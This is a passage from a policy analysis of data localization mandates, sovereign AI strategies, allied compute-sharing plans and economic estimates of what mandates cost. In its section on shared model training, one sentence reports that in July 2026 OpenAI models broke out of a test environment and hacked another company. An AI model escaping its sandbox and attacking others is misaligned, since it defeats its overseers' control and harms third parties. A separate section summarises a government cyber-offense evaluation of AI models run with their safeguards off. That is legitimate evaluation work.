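The United States has similar rules. Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026), in *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, point out that since 2015 the Defense Department has required cloud contractors to store the department's data on American territory. In 2023 federal agencies proposed extending the requirement to other government data. That year California also required medical records on reproductive health and gender-affirming care to stay in the state. California's case resembles Europe's, because the state presumably wanted to keep the records from the authorities of states with different laws.

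The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, published the paper, though the views in it are the authors' own. They defend the right to impose mandates more than any particular mandate. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids its members to make companies use local servers as a condition of doing business. The US government's recent deals with Malaysia and Cambodia require both countries to let data flow freely but place no such duty on the United States. Rangel and colleagues take this as a sign that American officials, too, want to keep the option to impose mandates.

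### Keeping the value of data at home

People in India or Kenya produce data every time they shop, search or see a doctor. Foreign companies collect much of it, train AI on it and sell the results back. Supporters of mandates compare this to exporting cotton and importing shirts. In 2018 an Indian government committee led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna cited building a domestic AI industry as one reason to keep personal data in the country. A draft e-commerce policy the next year had the slogan "India's Data for India's Development". India later retreated from a general mandate, and its 2023 privacy law lets companies send personal data to any country that the government hasn't blocked.

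A company that exports data can keep a copy, unlike one that exports cotton, so a ban on data exports helps local developers mainly by denying the same data to their foreign rivals. Suppose an Indian hospital chain can sell copies of its scans to two developers, one American and one Indian. The American developer would pay $10 million, but the Indian one would pay only $3 million because it would have to compete with a stronger rival that had the same scans. If a ban shuts out the American developer, the Indian one might pay $6 million for exclusive access, and the hospital chain's income from the scans would fall from $13 million to $6 million. India as a whole gains only if the Indian developer's extra profits and the skills its staff acquire are worth more than the $7 million the hospital chain loses.

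A ban looks better when the foreign company pays nothing for the data, as with records of what people search for or click on. But a rule that Google must store Indian search records in India gives Indian developers no right to use them. Google could train models on them in Mumbai and keep the profits. Rangel and colleagues worry that the largest companies will monopolize the data that smaller AI developers need, and a storage rule alone wouldn't prevent that. The government would also have to make the company share the data, or forbid it to train on them, as the EU's proposal would for some public contracts.

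### Time for domestic suppliers to grow

A new cloud company has high costs because it has few customers, and the resulting high prices help keep customers away. Guaranteed demand could let it grow, which would lower its cost per customer, give its engineers experience, and lead software companies to begin adapting their products to its service. Economists call this the infant-industry argument. John Stuart Mill, who otherwise favored free trade, accepted it on condition that the protection was temporary and that the industry could later survive without it. Later economists added that the eventual gains must exceed the cost of the protection.

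Suppose public buyers pay domestic clouds $200 million a year more than they would pay foreign ones for five years, or $1 billion in total. If the domestic companies can then compete unaided, and the extra competition lowers prices by 3 percent in a $10 billion market, customers save $300 million a year and recover the cost in a little over three years, ignoring interest. If the companies still need protection after ten years, the extra spending will have reached $2 billion without any savings for customers.

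Supporters of European industry complain that the EU's proposal offers too little demand for this to work. Nolan reports that only around 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, with the rest open to all suppliers. Critics object that sheltered companies have little reason to improve. Both could be right, since a small protected market might keep weak companies in business without making them large enough to compete.

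Guaranteed customers also can't remove every obstacle. Nolan lists high energy costs and scarce capital among the reasons Europe has built too few data centers. The Commission wants €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, cloud computing, AI and related technology, but has not confirmed where the money will come from. A European cloud company with plenty of customers could still pay more than its American rivals for electricity and loans, which would keep its prices higher even as it gained experience.

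## The case for selective control and shared supply

Some researchers agree with critics of mandates that almost no country can produce its own chips, clouds and frontier models, but also agree with supporters that relying on foreign ones without any protection is unsafe. They want governments to control a few sensitive uses at home, keep a modest fallback, share costs with allies and negotiate guarantees for the rest.

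Hanna Dohmen and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) call this "hybrid sovereignty" in a chapter for the Oxford Semiconductor Conference (2026). They argue that a country has few choices over chips, because American companies design nearly all the leading ones and firms in Taiwan and South Korea make them. It has many choices over data, since it can decide where sensitive records go and what local material to train on. Models fall in between, because most countries can't afford to train a frontier model but can adapt an open-weight one, as Taiwan did with models from Meta and Google.

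They use the United Arab Emirates to show that money does little to help a country get chips. The Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt computing cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, and G42 needed the US government's permission to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia servers. Building local data centers may therefore make a country more dependent on the US government. Another CSET paper describes similar mixes of domestic and foreign technology elsewhere. India, for instance, develops models for its own languages, while much of its cloud computing runs on Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

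A small circle of people wrote many of the detailed proposals. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, co-wrote both *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026). Anton Leicht, another Carnegie fellow, also worked on the Foundation's paper. The people in this circle generally assume that the United States should remain the main supplier, which not every government would accept.

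### What governments want from sovereign AI

Carnegie and Stanford University held a workshop on sovereign AI on 17 June 2026, five days after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two best models. According to the resulting memo, Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, governments mostly want "AI agency", the ability to make and carry out choices that suit their national interests, rather than self-sufficiency. The organizers expect them to seek guaranteed access to foreign models and hardware while building some domestic capacity in case that access fails. The domestic efforts tend to focus on cheap models that work in local languages.

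Cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape control have played little part in these debates. Many governments worry more about dependence, market concentration and foreign companies taking the value of their data. The June order reinforced these priorities. American officials acted because they were concerned about dangerous capabilities, but people abroad mainly noticed that the United States could switch the models off.

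The memo also describes a wide gap between plans and capacity. Many national projects lack clear funding or technical staff, and governments often haven't decided which uses need a frontier model and which need only "good enough" AI. The workshop participants were experts from universities, companies and civil society, so these are largely outsiders' interpretations of what governments want.

### Local control for sensitive uses

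In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes secure domestic data centers for work related to national security, along with contracts that let the government run foreign developers' models there. Other users could keep buying AI from abroad. This amounts to a very narrow compute localization mandate, so most of the economy would avoid its costs.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can inspect, tax and negotiate with a company more easily if the company has sunk money into a local computing site than if it serves the country from another continent. But they concede that a model on a local machine falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it. A foreign government could stop the updates even if it couldn't reach the machine.

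The list of sensitive uses is also hard to keep short, since hospitals, banks and power companies can all make a case for being on it. This is partly because secrecy and capability are separate needs. A hospital may have to keep patient notes on local machines, but a modest open-weight model could summarize them. A company testing harmless open-source software for flaws may need the best model available but no secrecy. Only the hardest cases, such as defending a power grid, need both and therefore require a frontier model on protected local machines.

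### A small fallback

Governments were considering fallbacks well before 2026. In *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, Chavez (2024) found that worries about losing access to foreign models motivated projects in Japan and Singapore, and noted that open models could reduce the harm from such a loss.

For security work, open-weight models would only partly make up for losing access to the best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report a July test by British and American government evaluators of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, the best American models completed an average of 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. The evaluators also tested the models on 41 recent flaws in a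 browser engine. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models succeeded an average of 20 times.

Defenders need much the same skills to find their own weaknesses first, so a fallback of this kind would be useful but clearly inferior for security work. But the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less out of those models than the evaluators did. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. A country can fix many of those without a frontier model.

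Leicht worries that in normal times, a government that has paid for a domestic developer as a fallback may steer ministries and companies toward the developer's weaker product to keep it alive. The government may also put off negotiating for better models because it believes domestic models will soon catch up. He would give such developers limited support that doesn't penalize imports, and suggests that European allies share one, such as Mistral. But a developer with few customers still has to pay its staff, so governments might have to pay it a yearly fee to stay ready, as some do for power plants that run only in emergencies.

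Sharing would reduce that fee. Suppose ten countries each want a fallback. A team to adapt and test the model costs $300 million a year, and enough chips for one country's essential services cost $100 million. The ten countries would spend $4 billion if they acted separately, but $1.3 billion, or $130 million each, if they shared one team and bought ten sets of chips. They could need fewer chips if cut-offs affected one country at a time, but the June order affected every foreign country on the same day.

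In *Programmable Sovereignty*, the economists García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) address the objection that pooling only spreads the same vulnerability over more countries, since all of them still depend on the United States or China. They accept that the dependence remains but argue that shared computing makes it reversible, because members that are cut off can keep critical services running while they negotiate a return. This argument is reasonable for a cut-off lasting months but weaker for a permanent one, since the members would eventually have to replace their American-designed chips.

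### The assured-access bargain

Under an assured-access agreement, a supplier state would guarantee a partner country access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. The Stanford memo does not specify these commitments. They could include standards for protecting data centers or a duty to report AI incidents, both of which Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend for allies.

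The United States would have its own reasons to agree. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the American lead in AI is narrowing and that the country should become the world's default supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. The foundation wants the government to organize exporters into groups, address foreign worries about sovereignty through diplomacy, and help finance projects where capital is scarce.

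Leicht has worked out the buyer's side in more detail. A government would negotiate a framework agreement with the developers, covering its own use and setting terms for private customers. Different dangers need different protections:

- **Rising prices or worse versions.** Customers build their software so that they can switch to another developer's model.
- **Squeezed supply.** A developer short of computing power may serve its home customers first, and nobody can stockpile AI answers. The buyer spreads its purchases over suppliers with data centers in several countries and keeps some capacity at home.
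- **A complete cut-off.** No contract removes this danger, so the buyer needs secure domestic computing and a fallback model.

Many governments doubt that an American guarantee would hold. Just after the June controls ended, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that siding with a superpower doesn't guarantee a country the most advanced models in a crisis. Participants in the June workshop thought that without trust, assurances would matter less than each side's ability to hurt the other.

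Leicht replies to this doubt in an interview with Tom Reed, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026). He advises countries to deal with American companies instead of the American government. A country would build data centers quickly and offer the capacity to AI developers. In exchange, it would demand that any model on sale in the United States also be on sale there. If the American government later tried to cut the country off, the companies would lobby for an exemption to protect their investments.

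The June order shows the limits of this idea. Anthropic had to obey its government whatever its contracts said. It also switched the models off for Americans, so a parity clause would have had no effect for the first two weeks. Lobbying by large companies might well shorten a cut-off, but it could hardly prevent one that takes effect within hours.

A country can also back an agreement with a threat of its own. The workshop memo mentions critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable data and a large market as possible bargaining chips, but warns that they may work only once. If a country stops exporting a mineral until it regains access to a model, its customers will start looking for other mines, and its next threat will be less effective.

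One answer is that a threat can deter a cut-off without being carried out. Another is to rely on goods that are very hard to replace, such as chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML or South Korean memory chips. Leicht expects these goods to become more valuable as AI advances and wants governments to screen foreign takeovers of the companies that make them. Supporters disagree about how openly to use this power. Leicht would have governments threaten to withhold supplies if the United States tried to block an allied frontier model, whereas Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that treating such goods as leverage would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid.

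Neither answer helps a country that has nothing the United States badly wants. The memo reports that charities have begun to arrange deals between American developers and poorer countries for particular uses, but it is unclear whether these deals can grow. It is also harder to persuade countries to accept safety commitments when they worry more about jobs and development than about catastrophic risks.

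### Carnegie's Compute Coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition that would give the United States and its democratic partners a lasting stake in each other's computing. It would be a loose network without a formal organization, and its members wouldn't have to agree on every question of AI policy. They believe the United States needs partners because its power grid is strained and local opposition to data centers is growing. Allies could contribute sites, electricity and capital, and spreading construction across countries might reduce the opposition in each. The United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone.

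They advise against relying too heavily on the Gulf states, which build quickly but have close ties to China and lie within range of Iranian missiles. The Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States.

The plan's domestic advice comes from a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. The model adds up 12 years of costs and revenues, plus an estimate of the site's value afterward. A one-year delay cuts $543 million from the roughly $10 billion value of an American site, more than the $441 million lost if electricity prices double. That delay would make an American site less valuable than one in the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada or India. A site takes an estimated 22 months to begin operating in the Emirates and 24 in the United States, and Germany is the slowest of the ten.

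The researchers conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidizing electricity. Because developers value speed highly, a government that offers a fast track can ask for something in return, such as new clean power or payment for grid upgrades.

These results are rough. The model assumes that a data center earns the same revenue everywhere, although the researchers found cloud prices 23 percent higher in South Korea. They have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates of construction times outside the United States. Electricity also matters more where it is already expensive, as in Britain, where industrial users pay about three times the American price.

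Members would speed up security reviews of each other's investments, accept each other's AI safety tests, and adopt common rules on transparency and incident reporting. Countries with strong AI security institutes would do safety research together. Under the most ambitious proposal, the United States would favor members when it exports advanced chips, in exchange for shared standards on matters such as data center security. The Biden administration tried something similar with a rule that sorted countries into tiers, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues hope that a version negotiated with allies would last longer.

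They call allied worries about American reliability "understandable" but say that American technology and capital remain indispensable. That explains why allies need the United States but gives them no reason to trust it. The plan itself provides a better reason for trust, since a cut-off would cost American companies more if they had billions of dollars' worth of machines in allied countries. But the US government can withdraw a model without touching those machines, and the host may have no right to run anything else on them. An ally would be safer if its contracts let it take over some of the capacity in an emergency.

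### Buying and building together

The Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, published a plan that relies less on the United States. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the cost of large training runs, computing centers and testing, but each country would control how it used the results. Their governments would also set aside a fixed share of their purchases in fields such as telecommunications and critical infrastructure for contracts open to each other's suppliers.

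Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction a year. Most of that has nothing to do with AI, but half a percent of it would match, every year, the up to €10 billion that the EU and its members are offering for a new group of large AI computing centers.

Getting many governments to buy together is difficult because each would like the others to pay while it gets the data center and the jobs. The United States could also offer individual governments better terms to stay out. The Stanford memo suggests it would have reason to, because it might see an independent group as a national security threat. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling countries that they could not combine membership in Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American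 ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

To discourage free riding, Brookings would tie each member's access to its contribution and decide major allocations by supermajority, so that no single government could block the rest. It contrasts Airbus, which had binding orders from its first customers and a company responsible for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American hyperscalers. The access and voting rules could keep members from exploiting one another, but they do less to stop a country such as Japan from accepting a better American offer, so Brookings would start with a small group and keep working within Pax Silica where interests coincide.

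In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) argue that such a group should train its own frontier models, because even perfectly reliable access gives a country no say in how developers train and test theirs. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. A country that only buys such models can do little about the decisions that lead to such accidents. A partnership would let its members make those decisions, though the two researchers acknowledge that this wouldn't automatically make the members more cautious.

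The partnership would link data centers in several countries for a single training run. Developers have not yet shown that the newest methods of distributed training work at the scale of the largest models. Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing power as the United States. Leicht puts the cost of an allied frontier model at roughly $500 billion over four years, or an average of $125 billion a year, plus another $100 billion for every six months of delay. Five American companies alone expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Leicht thinks rich democracies could afford the project but probably won't try. It would need about three million advanced chips, and the US government could refuse to let Nvidia sell them.

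## How much mandates cost an economy

Published estimates of what localization mandates cost a whole economy range from zero to about 5 percent of GDP. They differ partly because some economists estimate the cost of a few existing storage rules, while others estimate what would happen if every country stopped all data from leaving. The rest of the variation comes from rough methods, whose results are reported with much more precision than the methods justify.

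The most thorough attempt to estimate these costs is a joint study by economists at the OECD and the World Trade Organization, published in 2025 and revised that August. They took the cost of local storage from a survey of firms and the cost of transfer restrictions from trade statistics. They also tried to estimate how much more customers buy when they trust a company with their data, which earlier studies had left out. They then used a general equilibrium model to estimate the combined effects on exports and GDP.

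### What 85 firms expected

The 16 and 55 percent increases in data management costs come from this survey, which was online for five weeks in May and June 2022. It drew over 400 views but only 85 complete answers, of which 25 came from Japan, nine from the United States and three from Britain. Three quarters of the firms were large, although duplicated fixed costs should hurt small firms most. The sample was not random, so firms that already worried about data rules may have been more likely to answer. The economists acknowledge this and treat the results as a "rebuttable presumption" for others to test.

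The 16 percent figure comes from a survey question about how much a firm's total data management costs, including equipment and legal costs, would rise if it had to keep a copy of some data in the country but could still send the data abroad. The survey then asked "by how much more" these costs would rise if the rule also banned transfers. The economists report the average answer, 55 percent, as the combined effect of the two rules. If firms took the question literally, they gave only the increase beyond their first answer, and the total would be about 71 percent. Around 30 percent of firms said they didn't know.

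The 55 percent figure is a poor one to quote by itself, because it depends largely on the arbitrary value given to a few firms and covers only data management costs, which made up about 11 percent of the average respondent's expenses. A 55 percent increase in those costs would raise total costs by about 6 percent, and a 16 percent increase would raise them by less than 2 percent.

The 55 percent figure does not seem to affect the study's GDP results. In the model, a worldwide storage rule raises data management costs by an average of 5.84 percent, with or without a transfer ban. A ban instead does harm through its effects on trade costs and trust.

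The 5.84 percent is well below the survey's 16 percent, presumably in part because countries that already have storage rules would face no new cost. But the model's figures for single industries are also low. Its storage rule adds between 0.02 percent (food) and 0.39 percent (machinery) to an industry's total costs, while the survey averages imply about 1.8 percent. The model may therefore understate the cost of local storage.

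### Turning trade statistics into trade costs

The economists estimated what transfer restrictions cost exporters using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the obstacles between them, such as distance. They added the OECD's Digital Services Trade Restrictiveness Index, which scores each country's barriers to digital trade, and used trade data from 2014 to 2018 to estimate how much less a country exports when its score is higher.

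Under the index, a country that requires case-by-case permission for data transfers scores 0.04 points higher than one that relies on standard safeguards. The economists converted that difference into a cost, as a share of the price of the goods or services exported:

trade cost = exp(−ΔI × β / θ) − 1

Here ΔI is the change in the index, β is its estimated effect on exports, and θ measures how sharply trade falls when costs rise. For all industries together, β is about −9. If θ were 5, the stricter rule would act like a tax of roughly 7 percent on exports. The study's own figures range from 1.6 percent for computer equipment to 23 percent for "other business services".

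These figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The index covers many kinds of digital barrier, and the method assumes that data rules adding 0.04 points to the index do the same harm as any other barrier adding 0.04 points. It puts the cost at 10.5 percent for food, more than six times the figure for computers, and it's hard to see why a rule about data would have that effect. The index also gives the same score to countries that let firms choose their own safeguards and countries that require official approval of the destination, so the model treats a light transfer restriction and one like the GDPR alike.

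The gravity results give another reason for caution. The published coefficients imply that two countries with a trade agreement trade about 64 percent less than a similar pair without one, and that neighbors trade 56 percent less than countries that don't share a border. Gravity studies usually find that trade agreements and shared borders increase trade. The method may explain the difference, because it compares a country's exports with its domestic sales, which are usually far larger. The estimated effect of anything that applies only to foreign sales, including the restrictiveness index, may then include people's general tendency to buy from their own country. The equation has a separate term to prevent this, but the published table omits the result for it. If the index did absorb some of that tendency, the study overstates what data rules cost.

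### The value of trust

About 55 percent of the firms thought that rules requiring safeguards could increase their sales by making customers trust them more. On average, firms expected sales to rise by 13.5 percent if they could choose the safeguards and by 12.5 percent if a public authority had to approve them. They expected data management costs to rise by 9.5 percent in the first case and about 11 percent in the second.

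The economists divided the change in sales by the change in costs, then multiplied this ratio by the trade costs from the gravity model to project a change in sales. They converted that projection into a change in what customers are willing to pay.

The ratio compares percentages of very different amounts. A 9.5 percent rise in data management costs equals only about 1 percent of a typical respondent's total expenses, while a 13.5 percent rise in sales is a large sum. If firms believed both figures, they would be lobbying hard for privacy law. The method also sets the value of trust in proportion to trade costs, so if the gravity model overstates the cost of data rules, the method overstates the value of trust too. Another limitation is that the survey questioned companies rather than their customers.

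The model's treatment of bans is even more doubtful. In the model, when a country replaces safeguards with a ban or case-by-case permission, its exporters lose the trust that the safeguards had earned. But some customers might trust a company more if their data couldn't leave the country. The OECD/WTO economists gave local storage no trust benefit because only 15 percent of firms expected one, and those firms put it at about 3 percent of sales. The economists presented the study with the same figures in February 2026 and called it "a first stab" that needs better measures of trust.

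### What the model finds

The WTO's Global Trade Model starts from a picture of the world economy in 2017. The economists split data management off as an industry of its own, changed the costs and willingness to pay, and let prices, production and trade adjust. Firms in the model differ in productivity, and only the most productive can afford to export, so higher trade costs push some of them out of foreign markets. Each scenario has every country act at once:

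| What all countries do | World GDP | World exports | GDP, high-income countries | GDP, low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove existing localization mandates | +0.18% | +0.26% | small change | over +1% |
| Require local storage, allow transfers | +0.04% | +0.19% | −0.1% | about +1% |
| Require local storage and ban transfers in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.56% | −0.95% | largest loss of any group | smaller loss |
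| Require local storage and ban transfers for all data | −4.63% | −8.49% | about −5.3% | about −2.5% |
| Remove all rules on data transfers | −0.91% | −2.12% | about −1.5% | just under +0.5% |
| Adopt transfer rules with safeguards | +1.77% | +3.60% | about +0.5% | about +5% |
| Require case-by-case permission between rival blocs | −0.94% | −1.76% | about −0.9% | about −0.5% |
| Require case-by-case permission for all transfers | −4.53% | −8.45% | about −5.3% | about −2.5% |

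Universal local storage appears as a tiny gain because, in this scenario, countries that now ban transfers switch to a milder storage rule. Their gain slightly outweighs the cost to countries that had no mandate. The OECD's summary, however, says that universal storage would reduce world GDP by "less than 0.1%". The gain in the body of the report is probably not a misprint, since it also appears in the February 2026 slides and in ITIF's *Data Flow Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025), published two months before the revision.

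A breakdown in the study's annex is more useful than either number to a government considering a new storage rule. Loosening bans adds 0.14 percent to world GDP, and the extra cost of storing data locally subtracts 0.10 percent. High-income countries, most of which would be tightening their rules, lose about 0.1 percent. A reasonable estimate for the cost of an economy-wide storage rule is therefore about 0.1 percent of GDP, or perhaps two or three times that if the survey's 16 percent is more accurate than the model's 5.84 percent.

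The same breakdown shows how much these estimates depend on trust. Of the 4.63 percent loss from banning all transfers, 2.72 points come from trade costs, 1.81 from lost trust and 0.10 from local storage. Without the doubtful assumption that a ban makes customers less trusting, the loss would be about 2.8 percent. Trust also accounts for 0.13 points of the 0.18 percent gain from removing existing mandates. Abolishing all transfer rules would raise world GDP by 1.28 percent if only trade costs changed, but would lower it by 0.91 percent once the fall in trust is included.

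High-income countries would lose the most from bans on cross-border data transfers because they would face new trade costs and lose the trust that their current safeguards create. Many poorer countries have no such safeguards, and some already restrict transfers, so they would lose less from a ban and could gain more from reform.

The income groups are crude, though. The low-income group consists of two blocks, one in Asia and one in Africa. The model treats each block as a single economy, so Rwanda and Ethiopia share one result. The high-income group includes a block that combines Pakistan and Sri Lanka with New Zealand and Hong Kong.

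The report is also inconsistent in places. The summary puts the cost to high-income countries of abolishing transfer rules at over 2 percent of GDP, while the main text puts it at around 1.5 percent. The main text also gives regional losses of 6 to 11 percent from universal restrictions, which can't be right if the world as a whole loses 4.5 percent. These inconsistencies don't change the ranking of the scenarios, in which bans cost far more than storage rules, but they do mean the estimates aren't reliable to the second decimal place.

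### Earlier estimates from ECIPE

In 2014 van der Marel and colleagues at ECIPE used an older general equilibrium model to estimate how data laws that seven jurisdictions had recently proposed or passed would affect GDP. The estimated losses ranged from 0.1 percent in India to 1.7 percent in Vietnam, with 0.4 percent in the EU and 1.1 percent in China. If localization applied to every part of the economy, the estimated losses would be 1.1 percent each in the EU and South Korea, and 0.8 percent each in India and Brazil.

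People often cite these estimates as the costs of localization, but they also include the costs of privacy and security laws. The model included firms' costs of complying with privacy rules and the resulting effects on investment and research. In the model, domestic investment fell by 3.9 percent in the EU and 4.2 percent in Brazil.

Bauer and colleagues left these effects out of their 2016 ECIPE study of the EU, which CCIA's European arm supported. They found 22 rules that stopped data, most often company accounts and gambling records, from moving between member states. Removing these rules would add at most 0.06 percent to the EU's GDP, or €8 billion a year. If every member state made firms store and process all data within its borders, the EU would lose 0.37 percent of GDP, or €52 billion. Losses would range from 0.27 percent in Romania to 0.61 percent in Luxembourg, which depends heavily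 on finance.

The same think tank estimated in 2014 that full localization would cost the EU 1.1 percent of GDP, and in 2016 that it would cost 0.37 percent. The later figure is a better estimate of the cost of localization because it excludes the effects of privacy law. But it uses production patterns from 2007, which the researchers scaled up to the 2016 economy without changing how much data each industry used.

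### Earlier estimates from ITIF

ITIF instead used regressions, comparing countries and industries over time to see whether those with stricter data rules did worse. The results depend on how ITIF measured strictness, which it did in two very different ways.

In a 2021 ITIF study, Cory and Dascoli rated how tightly economies restrict data on a scale from 0 to 6. They estimated that over five years, a one-point rise cuts an economy's gross output by 7 percent and its productivity by 2.9 percent, and raises prices by 1.5 percent. They describe the 7 percent as a fall in trade, but gross output is everything an industry produces, including what it sells at home.

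The scale averages OECD indicators of general business regulation, such as the complexity of regulatory procedures, barriers in service industries, and how governments deal with interest groups, and doesn't count data rules. Cory and Dascoli chose these indicators as a proxy because they expected them to capture data restrictions along with other red tape. But a country that makes it hard to open a shop could also score as restrictive about data, so the regressions may only show that heavily regulated economies grow more slowly.

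The study also misapplies its regression result. The regression multiplies each country's score by the data intensity of each industry, measured by how much American firms in that industry spend on software per worker, but the study then treats the coefficient as the effect of the country's score alone. ITIF's next study multiplied the coefficient by average data intensity, which was between 6 and 7.5 for the countries it covered. Doing the same here would turn the 7 percent fall in output into roughly 35 percent, which is not believable.

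Cory and Dascoli estimated the relationship between data restrictions and economic output for 28 OECD countries, then applied it to China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. South Africa had the largest estimated loss, 9.1 percent of output between 2013 and 2018, because its data restrictiveness score had risen most.

*The Cost of Data Localization Policies* (Cory, Dascoli and Clay, 2022) clearly improves on the proxy by counting actual data rules instead. It scores each rule by multiplying a weight for directness (1 if explicit, 0.5 if not) by a weight for the kind of data covered. An explicit rule on payment data scores 1.25, one on health data 0.75 and one on government data 0.5. South Africa ranked second in the world on the old scale but is not among the 14 most restrictive countries on this index, which include Belgium, Denmark and Sweden. The correlation between the two indexes was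 only 0.16 in 2008 and 0.50 in 2018. ITIF advises against comparing the two sets of results directly.

Under the new estimate, Vietnam's existing and planned rules would lower its trade by 9 percent after five years. The rules would raise Vietnam's score by 2.8 points. Multiplying that increase by the data intensity of its trade, 6.76, gives about 19 units, and each unit lowers trade by 0.5 percent. The estimated declines are close to 6 percent for Bangladesh, Indonesia and Hong Kong, and 3.7 percent for Pakistan. Hong Kong was not considering such a law, so its estimate is for a hypothetical plan.

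The weights are a matter of judgment, and the researchers don't show how different weights would change the results. The trade regression doesn't separate the effect of data rules from that of other changes in a country at the same time, such as a general turn toward protectionism. China and India have the highest scores and also had very fast productivity growth, so in a separate test that included them, stricter rules went with faster productivity growth. When Cory and colleagues left both countries out, the relationship turned negative but was only weakly significant. Dropping outliers can be reasonable, but here it removed the two countries with the most localization. Meta, which would have to comply with many of these rules, helped fund the study.

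### Why the numbers are so far apart

| Study | Rule | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Marel and colleagues | New and proposed data laws, including privacy laws, in seven jurisdictions | GDP | −0.1% to −1.7% |
| van der Marel and colleagues | Localization across the whole economy | GDP | −0.7% to −1.1% |
| Bauer and colleagues | Removing 22 rules inside the EU | EU GDP | up to +0.06% |
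| Bauer and colleagues | Full localization by every EU member state | EU GDP | −0.37% |
| Cory and Dascoli | One more point on a 0 to 6 scale of general regulation | Gross output | −7% |
| Cory and colleagues | Existing, planned or hypothetical rules in five Asian economies | Trade | −3.7% to −9% |
| OECD/WTO | Storage rules and transfer bans for all data, worldwide | World GDP | −4.63% |

ITIF's estimates look largest partly because they don't measure GDP. Trade can fall much more than GDP because firms and customers switch to domestic suppliers. Cory and colleagues cite a study by RAPID, a Bangladeshi research group, which estimated that rules like India's or Vietnam's would cut Bangladesh's exports of digital services by 29 to 44 percent but its GDP by only 0.6 to 0.9 percent.

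The GDP estimates differ mainly because the rules they cover differ in scope. Removing a few accounting and gambling rules inside Europe affects GDP much less than closing every border in the world to data. But scope doesn't explain why the OECD/WTO estimate of the loss from full localization is so much larger than ECIPE's 0.37 percent for the EU. ECIPE's 2016 model counted the higher price of data services and the resulting loss of productivity. The OECD/WTO model adds a charge on exports in almost every industry, from food to consulting, and a loss of trust. Local storage, the part closest to what ECIPE measured, lowers GDP by only about 0.1 percent, both in high-income countries and in the world as a whole.

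The low estimates are more reliable than the high ones. Data storage is a small part of most firms' costs, so making it somewhat more expensive can't reduce GDP by much. Whether a transfer ban costs 1 percent or 5 percent of GDP depends on how badly it disrupts exports, and the evidence on that is poor.

No study in the table estimates the cost of rules about who owns the servers, such as the upper assurance levels in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The OECD/WTO scenarios also can't show what one country would lose by acting alone.

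### What AI and insurance would change

None of these models has a separate AI sector. The OECD/WTO survey closed in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, and the model represents the 2017 economy, which included very little spending on AI. If companies now spend a much larger share of their budgets on computing, a rule that makes computing more expensive should cost more. Bauer and colleagues estimated that doubling the use of data services could raise the EU's loss from full localization from 0.37 to as much as 0.8 percent of GDP.

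Some evidence suggests that AI also makes trade more sensitive to data rules. A 2023 paper by Ruiqi Sun and Daniel Trefler, cited by the OECD and WTO, found that adopting AI increased a digital service's foreign users tenfold, but that the effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows.

The models also leave out benefits. They assume that foreign suppliers are always available, so they assign no value to a domestic alternative as insurance. The OECD/WTO economists acknowledge that their model omits the economies of scale and network effects that might let a protected industry become competitive, and say that no available trade model includes them.

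The estimates can still help to judge the insurance argument. In the earlier example, paying $1 billion a year to halve a $20 billion loss made sense if the yearly chance of a cut-off was above 10 percent. If that country has a GDP of $1 trillion, a storage rule that costs 0.1 percent of GDP also costs $1 billion a year. Storage rules and transfer bans in finance, telecoms and IT services cost 0.56 percent, or $5.6 billion, so the same protection would justify them only if the chance were above 56 percent. A ban on all transfers costs $28 billion a year even without the loss of trust. That is more than the $20 billion loss from a cut-off, so the ban would not make sense as insurance at any probability unless a cut-off would do far more damage.

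These calculations favor mandates because they leave out the cost of the chips and fallback model that a country would also need to withstand a cut-off.

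## Do data rules bring data centers home?

Governments that restrict data exports often hope to attract data centers, but the restrictions can either increase or reduce construction. Companies that can no longer easily process customer data abroad need servers in the country. The restrictions also make computing more expensive, so companies may buy less of it. The economic models in the previous section don't show which effect is larger because they don't include where companies build data centers.

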